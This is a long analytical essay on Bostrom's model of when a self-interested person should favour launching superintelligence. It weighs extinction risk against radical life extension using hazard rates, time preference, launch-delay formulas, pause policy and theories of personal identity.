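The ceiling on consumption therefore barely weakens Bostrom's conclusion. If all 1,400 years also reached the ceiling of 7, the woman's break-even risk would rise only from 97.1% to 97.6%. It would fall to a few per cent only if she thought that extra years lose their value too.

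### When each year adds less than the last

Perhaps each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, which would explain why few people would take a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan. Bostrom models this with another curvature parameter, this one for years of life instead of dollars. His middle value is 0.26, which makes a life of T years worth T^0.74. He takes it from health economics studies, where estimates of the exponent usually fall between 0.65 and 0.85.

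With an exponent of 0.74, eighty years are worth 1.67 times as much as forty. The woman's break-even risk for a doubled lifespan is 40%, so she should refuse the coin flip. She would need about 102 years to accept a 50% risk. But 1,400 years are still worth nearly fourteen times as much as forty, and her break-even risk for them is 93%. Even the lowest estimate, 0.65, gives 90%. Diminishing returns can therefore be strong enough to rule out the coin flip and still leave Bostrom's main result almost unchanged.

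This is because T^0.74 has no ceiling. Suppose instead that the value of T more years is 1 − exp(−T/40), which can never exceed 1. Forty more years then have a value of 0.63, so even an endless life would justify a risk of only 37%.

The table gives worked examples for the two curves and for a slower one that levels off over 250 years instead of forty. Bostrom checks his results with a curve like the slower one, though he applies it to years he has already discounted for time.

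| Value of T more years | Break-even risk for 80 years | For 1,400 years | For endless life |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 50% | 97% | approaches 100% |
| T^0.74 | 40% | 93% | approaches 100% |
| 1 − exp(−T/250) | 46% | 85% | 85% |
| 1 − exp(−T/40) | 27% | 37% | 37% |

On all three curved scales she should refuse the coin flip, but her threshold for the long life ranges from 37% to 93%. Under the 250-year curve she should take more risk than under T^0.74 when the prize is eighty years, but less when it is 1,400 years. So her attitude to a doubled lifespan is a poor guide to how much risk she should take for a life of many centuries.

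The 37% figure also depends on her living exactly forty more years. If forty is an average and she has the same chance of dying every year, she might die next year or live to a hundred. Because the curve levels off, the years she could lose by dying early are worth more than the extra years she could gain by living long. Her present prospects are then worth 0.5 instead of 0.63, and the threshold for endless life rises to 50%.

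On the forty-year curve, the next forty years hold 63% of all the value the rest of her life could have, however long it lasted. The forty years after that hold another 23%, and everything beyond 120 years holds 5%. Some people may feel this way about their lives. But the curve still gives a threshold of 37%, which is not a small risk.

To bring the threshold down to 5%, she would have to think that her remaining forty years hold 95% of everything she could gain from living. On a curve of the same shape, more than half of that value would have to come from the next ten years. She would then care very little whether she died at eighty or at a hundred and twenty, even in perfect health. People who, on purely selfish grounds, would accept only a tiny risk from AI must believe something like this, unless they expect success to bring them few extra years or fear fates worse than death.

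She would have the same thresholds if she valued later years in full but disliked gambling. The two explanations differ when there is no gamble. She should give up a great deal for a guaranteed treatment that lets her live for centuries if she merely dislikes risk, but relatively little if she thinks later years are worth less.

### Caring less about later years

Later years could also count for less simply because they are later. With a pure time preference of 3% a year, a good year 23 years from now counts half as much as a good year now, and one a century away counts 5% as much. This discount is separate from the chance that she will die before then. As Bostrom points out, the hazard already covers that chance, so including it in the discount rate would count it twice.

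When hazards are constant, the rate r adds to the hazard m, so a life is worth 1/(m + r) years instead of 1/m. The woman's forty years are then worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 years, and the 1,400 years are worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. The long life is worth only 1.8 times as much as the short one, so her break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.

An ordinary-looking discount rate therefore lowers the threshold far more than Bostrom's curvature does, and it makes the quality of life matter again. The table shows this for the rates he calls low, medium and high.

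| Pure time preference | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% | 96% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% | 94% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 93% |

At a 3% discount rate, doubling the quality of the long life raises her threshold by 28 percentage points instead of one and a half, because the better years would start immediately, while most of the extra years are too far away to count for much. The dispute about how good utopia would be therefore matters to an impatient person. If a healthy life became only 1.1 times as good, her threshold at that rate would be 49%.

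Bostrom's main results on diminishing value combine curvature with time preference, using a 3% rate, an exponent of 0.74 and life twice as good. With these settings, launching at once is better for her than never launching if the risk of death is below 61%. If life is only as good as before, the threshold is 35%.

The weight these numbers deserve depends on whether a prudent person should have any pure time preference. Houlden says the American and British governments apply discount rates of roughly 2% to 4%. But governments discount partly because they expect people to be richer later, which is not a reason for the woman to care less about her own future.

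There is also a good argument that such a preference is imprudent. At 3% a year, a woman of forty should give up three good years in her eighties to get one good year now. She will probably regret this when she reaches her eighties, because those years counted for less only because they were far away when she chose. Many people do care less about their distant future, and we would have to respect this if prudence depended on their actual preferences, but not if it depended on how well their lives went in total.

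Impatience gives the same formula as the levelling curve, but for different reasons. If a woman discounts future years at 2.5% a year, the value to her of T more good years is proportional to 1 − exp(−T/40). If she reaches 150, she will care about her next year as much as she cares about next year now. Someone who thinks that people can have enough of life would say that by 150 she had already had most of what life could give her.

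### The full cup

Bostrom discusses a blunter version of this last idea, which he calls the "full cup" view. On this view, a person is like a cup that holds about seventy years of life. Dying before the cup is full is unfortunate, but living much longer doesn't make anyone significantly better off. He distinguishes this from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which people who die young have been cheated of the share that others get. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would be about that long, but the cup would still hold about seventy years.

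Suppose the woman is forty and would otherwise die at eighty. On a strict version of the view, she will have had all the good she can get from life by seventy, so a longer life adds nothing and her break-even risk for it is zero. Success could justify some risk only by improving the thirty years before then. Her seventy-five-year-old mother would lose nothing by dying, even if she could otherwise live much longer.

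Bostrom replies that the view confuses age with what usually comes with it. Old people today often have several illnesses, failing abilities and few surviving friends, so more years of this can understandably seem unattractive. But superintelligence might restore their health, and their friends and family could expect to live on as well. It is hard to see why a year of that life should be worthless just because it came after the seventieth. He adds that old people often want to go on living even now. Hospital patients over eighty would give up little of their remaining time for excellent health, and when researchers asked the survivors again a year later, they would give up even less.

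The reply works well against anyone who imagines a long life as a long old age. It works less well against someone who thinks that a life can be complete, as a story can, and that more years would then add nothing, however healthy. MacLean's view is close to this. But the strict version of the view implies that a healthy woman of seventy-five looking forward to her granddaughter's wedding would lose nothing by dying the night before, and very few people can believe that.

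A softer version would give the years after seventy some small value. Suppose each of them counts a tenth as much as an earlier year, and that the woman would live for 1,400 more years if the launch succeeded. Declining would give her thirty full years and ten at a tenth, which together are worth 31 full years. Success would give her thirty full years and 1,370 at a tenth, worth 167 full years, so her break-even risk would be 81%. For that risk to fall to 31%, each later year would have to count only a hundredth as much as an earlier one.

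Her mother has perhaps ten years left. The discount, whatever its size, shrinks those ten years and the 1,400 in the same proportion, so her break-even risk is above 99% as long as a year after seventy is worth anything to her.

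## The view that a lasting prize can be waited for

Even with a break-even risk above 99%, the mother might prefer a launch in five years to one today if researchers could make the launch safer in the meantime.

With a bigger prize, anyone who dies before the launch misses more, which is a reason to hurry. But people also lose more if a launch fails when a later one would have succeeded. For a very large prize, these two effects cancel exactly.

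### When to stop waiting

Suppose a launch today has a 50% risk of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would cut that to 45%. The woman has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. If she is alive when a launch succeeds, she gets a prize worth V years.

Launching today is worth 0.5V. If she waits, she has to live through the year and then survive the launch, so waiting is worth 0.975 × 0.55 × V, or about 0.536V. (She also gets one more ordinary year, which hardly matters if V is large.) Waiting is better whether V is a thousand years or a billion.

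In general, let p be the risk today, p′ the risk next year and m0 her hazard. She should wait if (1 − m0)(1 − p′)V is greater than (1 − p)V. V cancels, which leaves

p − p′ > m0 × (1 − p′).

The left side is the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe. The right side is her chance of dying during the year multiplied by the chance that the launch would have succeeded. In the example, she gains 5 percentage points and loses 2.5% × 55%, or about 1.4 points. Once the risk reaches 10%, another year of the same work lowers it only to 9%. She would gain 1 point and lose 2.3, so she should stop waiting.

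If the risk falls continuously at a rate r, the two sides are equal when it reaches

m0/(m0 + r).

The table applies this to a risk that falls by 10% a year, for which r is 0.105. The last column shows how long she should wait if the risk starts at 50%.

| Yearly hazard | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 38 years |
| 0.76% | 7% | 19 years |
| 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
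| 6% | 36% | 3 years |

Someone old or ill enough to have a 6% hazard should therefore accept a far higher risk than a healthy young adult, even if both would get the same enormous prize.

The rule assumes that the prize will still be available later, and just as large. This seems reasonable for a cure for ageing, which would give a survivor about as many years in 2045 as in 2030. If the prize shrank by 1% a year, she should add that 1% to her hazard.

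### How fast people are dying

The 2.5% comes from Bostrom's assumption that people have forty years left. It is much too high as a death rate for the near future. It would mean about 200 million deaths next year, whereas his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the people alive.

The two figures differ because most people now alive are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away. An average over the rest of their lives is fine for deciding whether to launch at all, but the decision to wait another year depends on how many of them will die in that year.

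Ageing narrows the gap, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. If their death rate started at 0.76% and rose by a little under 4% a year, they would live for another forty years on average, which matches Bostrom's assumption. But the rate would be only 1.1% after ten years and wouldn't reach 2.5% for about thirty-two years. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch with this rising death rate would be in about fourteen years, when the risk would be 11%. With a constant death rate of 2.5%, it would be in nine years, when the risk would be 19%.

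Ageing makes more difference to an individual young person. If her annual risk of death stayed at 0.13%, a thirty-year-old American should wait thirty-five years, until the risk from the AI transition was about 1%. But adult death rates double roughly every eight years, so she should wait only about twenty years, until she is nearly fifty and the transition risk is 6%.

### Bostrom's launch date

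Bostrom derives the launch date for a prize of any size. He writes p0 for the risk today and m1 for the hazard after a successful launch, and finds that expected life is longest if the launch comes after

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, with his usual hazards of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the answer is 9.4 years. An infinitely long life would bring the date forward by only about three months.

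The next table works out what the woman gets from different delays in this case.

| Delay | Chance she dies first | Risk at launch | Chance of the long life | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| 5 years | 12% | 30% | 62% | 875 |
| 9.4 years | 21% | 19% | 64% | 910 |
| 15 years | 31% | 10% | 62% | 876 |
| 20 years | 39% | 6% | 57% | 813 |
| 40 years | 63% | 0.7% | 37% | 537 |

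Launching five years before or after the best date reduces her expected life by only about 4%, whereas launching today reduces it by 23%. Waiting forty years is worse than launching today because she would probably be dead by then, even though the launch would be almost perfectly safe.

The best delay is longest when safety work proceeds at a moderate speed. With a 50% risk today and Bostrom's hazards, she should launch at once if the risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year, because her chance of dying while she waits would outweigh the gain in safety. The longest wait, just under ten years, comes when the risk falls by about 8% a year. Faster progress shortens the wait because the work is finished sooner. Bostrom's table gives 3.9 years if the risk falls by 50% a year and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

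Longer waits require a higher starting risk. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by only 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3, an error one of his readers caught.) If launching is 99% likely to kill everyone and nobody can make it safer, she should never want the launch.

### Why a better life soon stops mattering

Making life after the launch better has the same limited effect as making it longer. Bostrom's formula for the risk at which to launch, with quality and pure time preference included, can be rearranged into a product of two numbers:

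launch risk = break-even risk × (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r),

where ρ is the rate of time preference. The first number is her answer to the question of launching now or never. It grows with the prize but can't exceed 100%. The second doesn't depend on the prize at all. With no time preference, equal quality and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the product is 97.1% × 19.2%, or 18.6%. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, she should still wait until the risk was down to 19.2%.

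The table shows the best delay in years, again for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Life after the launch | No time preference | 3% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality | 9.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Twice as good | 9.2 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| A thousand times as good | 9.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

A patient person can choose a launch date without considering how good life will be afterward. An impatient person should launch earlier if life will be better, but nearly all of this effect comes from the first tenfold improvement. A further hundredfold improvement makes the best date about six months earlier.

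Impatience can favor either waiting longer or launching sooner. If life after the launch is only as good as before, the gain is extra centuries in the distant future. An impatient person cares little about those, so she has more reason to protect the decades she already has. If life will be much better, each year of delay is a year without that improvement, and she minds this more than a patient person would. At a 3% discount rate, the effect reverses when life becomes about 1.23 times as good. An impatient person who is healthy and expects only Amodei's cures, which would make her life about 1.1 times as good, should therefore wait longer than a patient one, while impatience should probably lead someone with severe depression to wait less.

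Delays become very long if people are impatient, their quality of life stays the same after the transition, and safety work is slow. With an 80% risk that falls by 0.1% a year and a 3% time preference, Bostrom's table gives a delay of 612 years. Nobody alive now would benefit from a launch that late unless something else had cured ageing first, so in practice this amounts to never launching.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under his main settings for diminishing value is 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is 20.6%. If the risk starts at 99%, the best wait is 14.4 years and the risk at launch is 21.6%. A higher starting risk therefore delays the launch much more than it raises the risk she should accept.

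### The case for a late pause

The analysis so far assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate, but safety researchers may learn much more once they can study the actual system. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can build a superintelligence, so researchers have to work with theory and weaker systems. In the second, the system exists but its developers delay its launch. They can test it under controlled conditions, change it, and use it to help with the safety work.

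He expects a burst of progress at the start of the second phase and then diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, he assumes the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

If a system becomes available with a 50% risk, the first burst cuts this to 35% and the following year cuts it to 26%. Another year would reduce the risk by 1.3 points, but the woman would have a 2.5% chance of dying in that year. With a 74% chance of success, this would lower her chance of living to see a successful launch by 1.9 points, so she should launch after about 1.3 years. Bostrom gets the same answer from his full model. Many of the delays in his tables are 3.6 months or 1.3 years because he assumes that progress slows at those points.

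The same calculation explains the other half of his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety work progresses by only 5% a year before the system exists, an extra year of it would also lower the final risk by 1.3 points, but she would lose 1.9 by waiting. She should want developers to build the system quickly and then pause. Bostrom also considers a case where the decision-maker can shorten the first phase, which would otherwise last five years. If the risk is 50%, the best choice is to skip that phase entirely and still pause for 1.3 years afterwards.

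But this advice depends heavily on the 2.5%. At the actual death rate of 0.76%, an extra year loses about 0.6 points and still gains at least one. A patient person with average prospects then has no reason to rush to the late pause, which should last a little over six years instead of 1.3. A 3% time preference would give her a reason to rush again, because she would add it to the death rate. The case for the late pause is therefore stronger than the case for rushing to it. It needs only the assumption that researchers learn more from the real system than from its predecessors, which seems likely.

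A late pause also gives time for tests. Bostrom models a developer who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and gives equal weight to seven possible levels of risk from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The system's probability of failing a test equals its risk. If the first test came before any safety work, a pass would lower the developer's average estimate of the risk to about 20% and a fail would raise it to about 80%.

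In most of his scenarios, such tests change the average launch date by months or a couple of years. Sometimes they lead to a longer pause and a safer launch, and sometimes reassuring results shorten the pause. Either way, the developer does better by responding to evidence than by fixing a date in advance, provided that a failed test stops the launch.

### Humanity's clock and one person's

Binder's earlier model applies the same reasoning to humanity's survival. The decision is when to deploy a superintelligence that might cause extinction but would protect us from other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The hazard is the yearly chance that one of those threats wipes us out before we deploy it.

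Binder assumes a hazard of 0.1% for each year of waiting and a deployment risk that falls by 10% a year. Under those assumptions, humanity should launch when the deployment risk reaches about 1%. For someone who cares only about her own survival, the yearly hazard also includes personal dangers such as heart attacks and car crashes. If that hazard is 2.5%, Bostrom's figure, she should favor launching when the deployment risk reaches 19%. Starting from a deployment risk of 50%, the best wait is about thirty-eight years for humanity and about nine for her.

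But neither should wait forever. As Binder points out, a constant background risk eventually destroys anyone who keeps waiting, so some launch date is always better than never. The argument assumes that success would remove the background risk, and it leaves out outcomes worse than extinction, which could make never launching the best choice.

A pseudonymous writer born in 2001 puts numbers on the personal version in *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*. The model of "immortality or death by AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people at most things) combines American death rates, a forecast in which AGI most likely arrives around 2034, and the writer's own fairly pessimistic view of the risk. It assumes an 80% chance that survivors eventually see a cure for ageing, on average five years after AGI. Thousands of simulated futures end as follows for the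 writer.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies because of AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever cures ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before the cure | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing cured | 43% |

Speeding up AI could at best save the writer from the first outcome, and it would make the second more likely. Safety work reduces the second without increasing the first. The writer concludes that safety work and healthy living are better choices than acceleration, even for the vast majority of purely selfish people. This seems right for the young, but the balance could be different for an eighty-year-old, who is much more likely to die before AGI arrives.

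The result depends on the inputs. If AGI is forecast to arrive later and its risk falls from 15% to 1% by 2060, AGI kills only 1% to 4% of most age groups, and many more people die waiting for it. A reader also doubted the five-year gap, since experiments on ageing need time for people to age. A longer gap would make people less likely to live to see the prize. If their yearly risk of dying were constant, this would lower their chances by the same proportion for every launch date, so the best date would not change. Because that risk rises with age, a long gap gives older people more reason to hurry.

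The argument gives a purely selfish person little reason to work on AI safety themselves. The writer estimates that one person's safety career lowers the risk by a few millionths, while living healthily and avoiding danger raises their chance of living until AGI by about one percentage point, which is thousands of times more. A purely selfish person should therefore want others to work on AI safety, and should take ordinary precautions such as wearing a seat belt.

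### What could make waiting cheaper

A medical breakthrough would lower people's risk of dying while they wait, so delay would do less harm. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait fifty years for a nearly safe launch with no more risk of dying first than they now face over ten years.

DaystarEld, one of the paper's critics, objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. His main tables leave it out, though he models safety progress in great detail. The objection is fair, and the effect could be large. If ordinary medicine had already cured ageing, superintelligence could make the woman's life better but not longer. Suppose it made her life twice as good and she had no time preference. With a 50% risk that fell by 10% a year, she should wait about forty-seven years, and would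 have a 97% chance of living to see the launch.

The hazard could also rise, because systems a little weaker than superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or start wars. Bostrom thinks that if death rates changed suddenly at that stage, they would more likely rise than fall, because new medicines need years of trials before they save many lives. If he is right, this favours a shorter pause once such systems exist.

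### When a pause doesn't make anyone safer

All these delays depend on safety work reducing the risk at a known rate. If that is uncertain, the woman should multiply the yearly fall in risk by the chance that the work succeeds. With a 50% risk today and a 2.5% hazard, the first year of delay is worth it if there is at least a 22% chance that the work would cut the risk by 10% a year. At the actual death rate, a 6% chance is enough. If the work has achieved nothing after a few years, she can stop waiting.

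A delay that increases the risk is a bigger problem. Bostrom lists many ways this could happen. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so progress afterwards would be sudden and harder to control. A pause that came too early might also make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered.

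For example, suppose a year's pause has an 80% chance of cutting the risk from 50% to 45%, and a 20% chance of handing the lead to someone reckless and raising it to 60%. The expected risk is then 48%, so the pause lowers it by two points, which is more than the 1.3 points the woman loses by waiting. If the chance of handing over the lead is 30% instead, the pause lowers the risk by only half a point, which is less than she loses.

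One reader replied that most of the items on Bostrom's list are ways of failing to pause, not drawbacks of pausing. For instance, this is true of a treaty that countries secretly break. But someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause has to consider the pause they would probably get, which may not be the one they want.

Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. He compares it to standing beside cold water and deciding, minute after minute, to swim a little later. His own models don't lead to endless delay as long as the work is going to plan. A reader suspected they would, because someone who calculates today that she should wait three years might calculate the same thing next year. But the risk will have fallen by then, so a wait of 9.4 years becomes 8.4 a year later. A permanent pause would have to come from politics, or from people who keep finding new reasons to put off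 the launch.

These dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom thinks a pause in which a leading developer gives up part of its lead would do the least harm, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up. That may also make it very short. A government ban can last longer, but it is more likely to exempt the military or become permanent. An effective international ban would stop work from moving abroad, but it would need a powerful enforcement system and leave nowhere for development to continue if it lasted too long.

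### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Suppose it also postpones a successful superintelligence by two and a half days, during which about 425,000 people would die. If the launch has a 50% chance of success, the delay causes half of those deaths on average, or about 0.0026% of the people alive. The delay is therefore worth it for the average person if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than one part in 39,000.

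The required reduction in risk is small. If safety work normally cuts a 50% risk by 10% a year, it achieves that much in about four and a half hours. The six weeks therefore have to produce only a few hours' worth of safety progress that would not have happened otherwise. At a 5% risk, they would have to produce about three and a half days' worth, which still seems achievable. Giving a less careful competitor an advantage could easily outweigh such a small gain, though a delay of two or three days leaves little time for a competitor to benefit.

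The delay is less useful than a late pause of the same length, because it came before training, when researchers had no new model to study. It is also far too short to reduce a large risk by much. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's July proposal for a much longer delay, which would hold superintelligence back until 2040.

If developers could launch in 2028 with a 50% risk, and safety work would remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting until 2040 would reduce it to 14%. That twelve-year wait falls between the nine years supported by Bostrom's mortality hazard and the fourteen supported by actual death rates. So a person who cares only about her own life could reasonably favour a date around 2040, even if she expects the prize to be enormous. If the risk in 2028 would be only 5%, she should want the launch much sooner.

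## The view that the gain may not be ours, or cannot be known

Waiting for a safer launch makes sense for the woman only if she herself will enjoy what follows. Suppose the launch succeeds, and in 2900 somebody with her name is writing music that no present human could follow. That person remembers nothing of the 2020s and shares few of the woman's tastes. If she is no closer to the woman than a distant descendant would be, her happiness gives the woman no selfish reason to risk forty good years.

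### Three accounts of survival

On a bodily account of what matters in survival, the same brain has to go on living. Bernard Williams gave a well-known reason to take this seriously. If people were told that someone would torture them tomorrow, but would first erase their memories and change their character, most would still dread the pain. This suggests that they expect the pain to be theirs.

On a psychological account, a person survives only if her memories, intentions and character carry on. Gustafsson and Kosonen distinguish direct connections from chains of overlapping ones. Someone of eighty who remembers being forty is directly connected to the forty-year-old. She may remember nothing of being five, but a chain of overlapping memories still connects her to the child. Derek Parfit and David Lewis both wavered over whether the direct connections or the chain mattered. The difference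 is small over an eighty-year life, but in a thousand-year life it could decide whether she has any stake now in its final years.

On a third account, a person lasts as long as her stream of consciousness, in which each moment of experience flows into the next. Dreamless sleep is an obvious difficulty, since it interrupts the stream every night without killing anyone. Barry Dainton, who defends a version of this account, answers that a person lasts as long as her capacity for such a stream, which a sleeping brain keeps.

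| What happens to her | Same living brain? | Psychological links? | Stream of consciousness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine stops her ageing | Yes | Yes, though they may fade | Yes |
| Doctors revive her frozen brain, but its memories have gone | Yes | No | Disputed |
| A computer runs a scan of her brain | No | Yes | Disputed |

The accounts disagree about freezing and uploading, but agree that she would survive the treatment behind the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom imagines learning that a scientist will switch off ageing in his cells tonight while he sleeps. He might worry that he would not wake up if the procedure failed, but not if it succeeded. Someone who is certain that an upload would be a stranger can therefore still accept the 97% threshold. However, the threshold could be lower if psychological links fade over a very long life in the same brain.

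### A weaker link and a smaller stake

The philosopher Walter Glannon argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because the person at the end of it would not be the person who began it. He thinks our memories and plans can't span enough time to keep us the same person.

Bostrom doubts Glannon's factual claims. He can easily think of projects that would take him hundreds of years, and old people often remember their early adulthood well. If medicine could improve memory, that would remove much of the problem. Even if Glannon is right, the woman's break-even risk remains high. If every year after the 200th has no value to her, the long life still gives her about 186 expected years that count, and her break-even risk is 79%. If her stake in her future instead shrinks steadily from full now to zero in 200 years, her break-even risk is 66%.

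Jeff McMahan turns the fading into a general theory in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. He holds that how much a person has at stake now in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how strongly her mind now is linked to her mind when the benefit arrives. He also requires the same brain to sustain those links, which combines the psychological account with the bodily one. His book *The Ethics of Killing* applies this theory to the beginning of life. *Stacking time relative interests* (2019) explains that, on this theory, an early embryo has no stake in the adult life ahead of it because it has no psychology, while a newborn has a slight stake.

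Bostrom's best-known reply compares the change to growing up. Adults don't remember infancy, and infants have no plans for middle age, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune for a child. This shows that a change can be good for someone even when it leaves few links between their earlier and later selves. But the woman is staking her life on the change, so she needs to know how good it is for her. McMahan can agree that growing up is good for the newborn and still say that the newborn has only a little at stake.

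The newborn does raise a different problem for McMahan. Many people think a baby who dies loses nearly everything, and at least as much as a young adult who dies. Anyone who believes this already accepts that a person can have a large stake in a life she will live with almost none of her present memories or desires, and so has little reason to discount the woman's later centuries.

If we do discount them, we can suppose, as with the endless simulation, that the links lose a fixed share of their strength each year. We can then use the same formula as for pure time preference, with the yearly loss in place of the discount rate.

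| Strength lost each year | Value now of forty expected years | Value now of 1,400 | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 0.1% | 38 | 583 | 93% |
| 1% | 29 | 93 | 69% |
| 2% | 22 | 48 | 54% |
| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% |

If the links between a person's present and future selves fade by 1% a year, the long life loses more than nine-tenths of its value to her now. The ordinary life also loses more than a quarter, because the woman of forty is not fully linked to herself at eighty, so the threshold falls only to 69%.

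These figures assume that she would change as fast after the launch as before it. If a successful transition lets people redesign their minds, she might change much faster. If she loses 1% a year now and would lose 3% a year afterwards, her break-even risk is 12%. She should refuse even a risk-free launch if she would lose more than about 3.4% a year afterwards, unless the new life were also better. At a loss of 5% a year, doubling the quality of the new life would bring her break-even risk back up to 28%.

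This creates a conflict between the two ways the gain could be large. The more a transformation improves a person's mind, the less of the improvement may go to her. Bostrom and Ord (2006) concede in *The Reversal Test* that a radical enough enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the original person. But she may be able to choose the pace of her enhancement, unlike the passage of time.

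Bostrom lists conditions that would help someone remain the same person through such changes. The changes should come slowly and add new abilities while leaving her able to use her old ones. She should agree freely to each step, keep her memories and many of her basic desires, and stay close to many of the same people. The result should also make sense as part of her life story. He adds that we shouldn't demand more of technology than of emigration or religious conversion, which can also change people a great deal.

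The conditions matter because they affect how much of her lasts in the long run. If some core of her never faded, the figures would be quite different from those in the table. For example, if a tenth of her present stake is permanent and the rest fades at 1% a year, the long life is worth 224 years to her now, instead of 93, and her break-even risk rises from 69% to 87%. Keeping a few memories and loyalties for a thousand years would increase her stake more than having a much fuller memory of the last decade.

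### Is it irrational to discount this way?

Arif Ahmed objects to discounting future benefits as a person's links to their later self weaken. People who discount the future at anything other than a steady rate can end up reversing their own plans, which lets others exploit them. Memories don't fade at a steady rate, so a discount that tracked them would have this problem.

Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that Ahmed's argument assumes people should always feel the same about benefits that are equally far off. Their example is someone who knows on Monday that she will lose many of her memories on Thursday. It seems reasonable for her to care more on Monday about Wednesday than she will care on Wednesday about Friday, although both are two days ahead. She also wouldn't have to reverse her plans if she multiplies the strengths of the links between each day and the next, because Thursday's loss then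 makes Friday count less than Wednesday by the same proportion on both Monday and Wednesday.

A harder question is whether to count only the stake the woman has now or also the stakes she will have later. At forty, she may have almost no stake in the year 2900. But if she lives that long, she will have a nearly full stake in it in 2899, and will be very glad that she took the gamble when she was younger. If we counted the stake she has at each later age in the year ahead, the discount would almost disappear. McMahan's account, applied to a decision at forty, leaves those later stakes out. That seems right for a theory of self-interest, but it oddly implies that she could refuse a long life as nearly worthless to her even if, were somebody to give it to her anyway, she might never regret having it.

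### Losing what one has

Even if the woman were certain she would survive, she might not want the new life. Bostrom grants that becoming posthuman might not be good for us, even if posthuman lives are very good. He imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who agrees that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life by every standard Bloggs accepts. That doesn't mean Bloggs would gain by turning into Haydn.

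Becoming posthuman might be bad for Mr Bloggs because he would no longer exist afterwards. It might also conflict with his commitments. For example, he may be so devoted to his wife that he would never go against her deepest wishes, and she wishes him to stay human. Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could then be bad for Bloggs overall, even though it would improve his health and understanding. Bostrom regards this as a special case, since most people could keep their promises better if they lived longer and knew more.

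The case may be less special than he thinks. People are attached to a trade that others depend on, or to teaching a child something the child couldn't easily learn elsewhere. These attachments are compatible with becoming posthuman, but they depend on people still being useful to one another. Some people who expect AI to give them far longer and happier lives still grieve for the ordinary lives they had planned. A young man may have hoped to raise children in a world like the present one. A machine might simulate that family for him, but he wouldn't be a father if the simulated children felt nothing, and if they did feel, he would have chosen to raise them in a worse world than the one outside.

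Bostrom's description of the first steps toward posthumanity includes a small example of such a loss. A man used to spend weekends in the pub, talking about football with old friends. As his mind improves, he finds new friends who discuss things that now seem more important to him. Bostrom presents this as part of an obvious improvement, and perhaps it is, but someone who loves those old friends has a reason to hesitate that doesn't depend on how good the conversation is. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in general, arguing that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that exists, even when we could replace it with something somewhat better.

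But declining the gamble doesn't preserve these things for long. Within forty years the woman's parents and many of her friends will be dead, and the place she grew up will have changed. A successful launch might let her keep the people but take away the way of life. For someone who cares mostly about particular people, attachment could be a reason to want the launch.

How far attachment lowers her threshold depends on how large the loss is compared with the gain. If grief for the old world made her first ten years in the new one worth nothing, the 1,400 years would be worth about 1,390, and her break-even risk would still be 97%. The same grief would matter far more if success made her years better but not more numerous. For a healthy woman whose forty years became 1.1 times as good, a loss worth four good years would cancel the gain.

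An attachment can outweigh the value of a much longer life only if nothing else would be worth having without it. Someone might feel that no number of good years would be worth having without her children, or without work that people needed. Some people do feel this way about their children. It is harder to believe that someone would feel this way about a job or a town, because people who lose those usually come to value something else.

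### The reversal test

Resistance to a new way of life can also be a mistake. People show status quo bias when they wrongly judge an option better because they already have it. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then invited them to swap. About half should have wanted to, but roughly 90% kept what they had. In a study of Californian electricity customers, 60% of those with reliable service preferred to keep it at its current price, and under 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58% preferred their own service, and under 6% wanted the reliable one.

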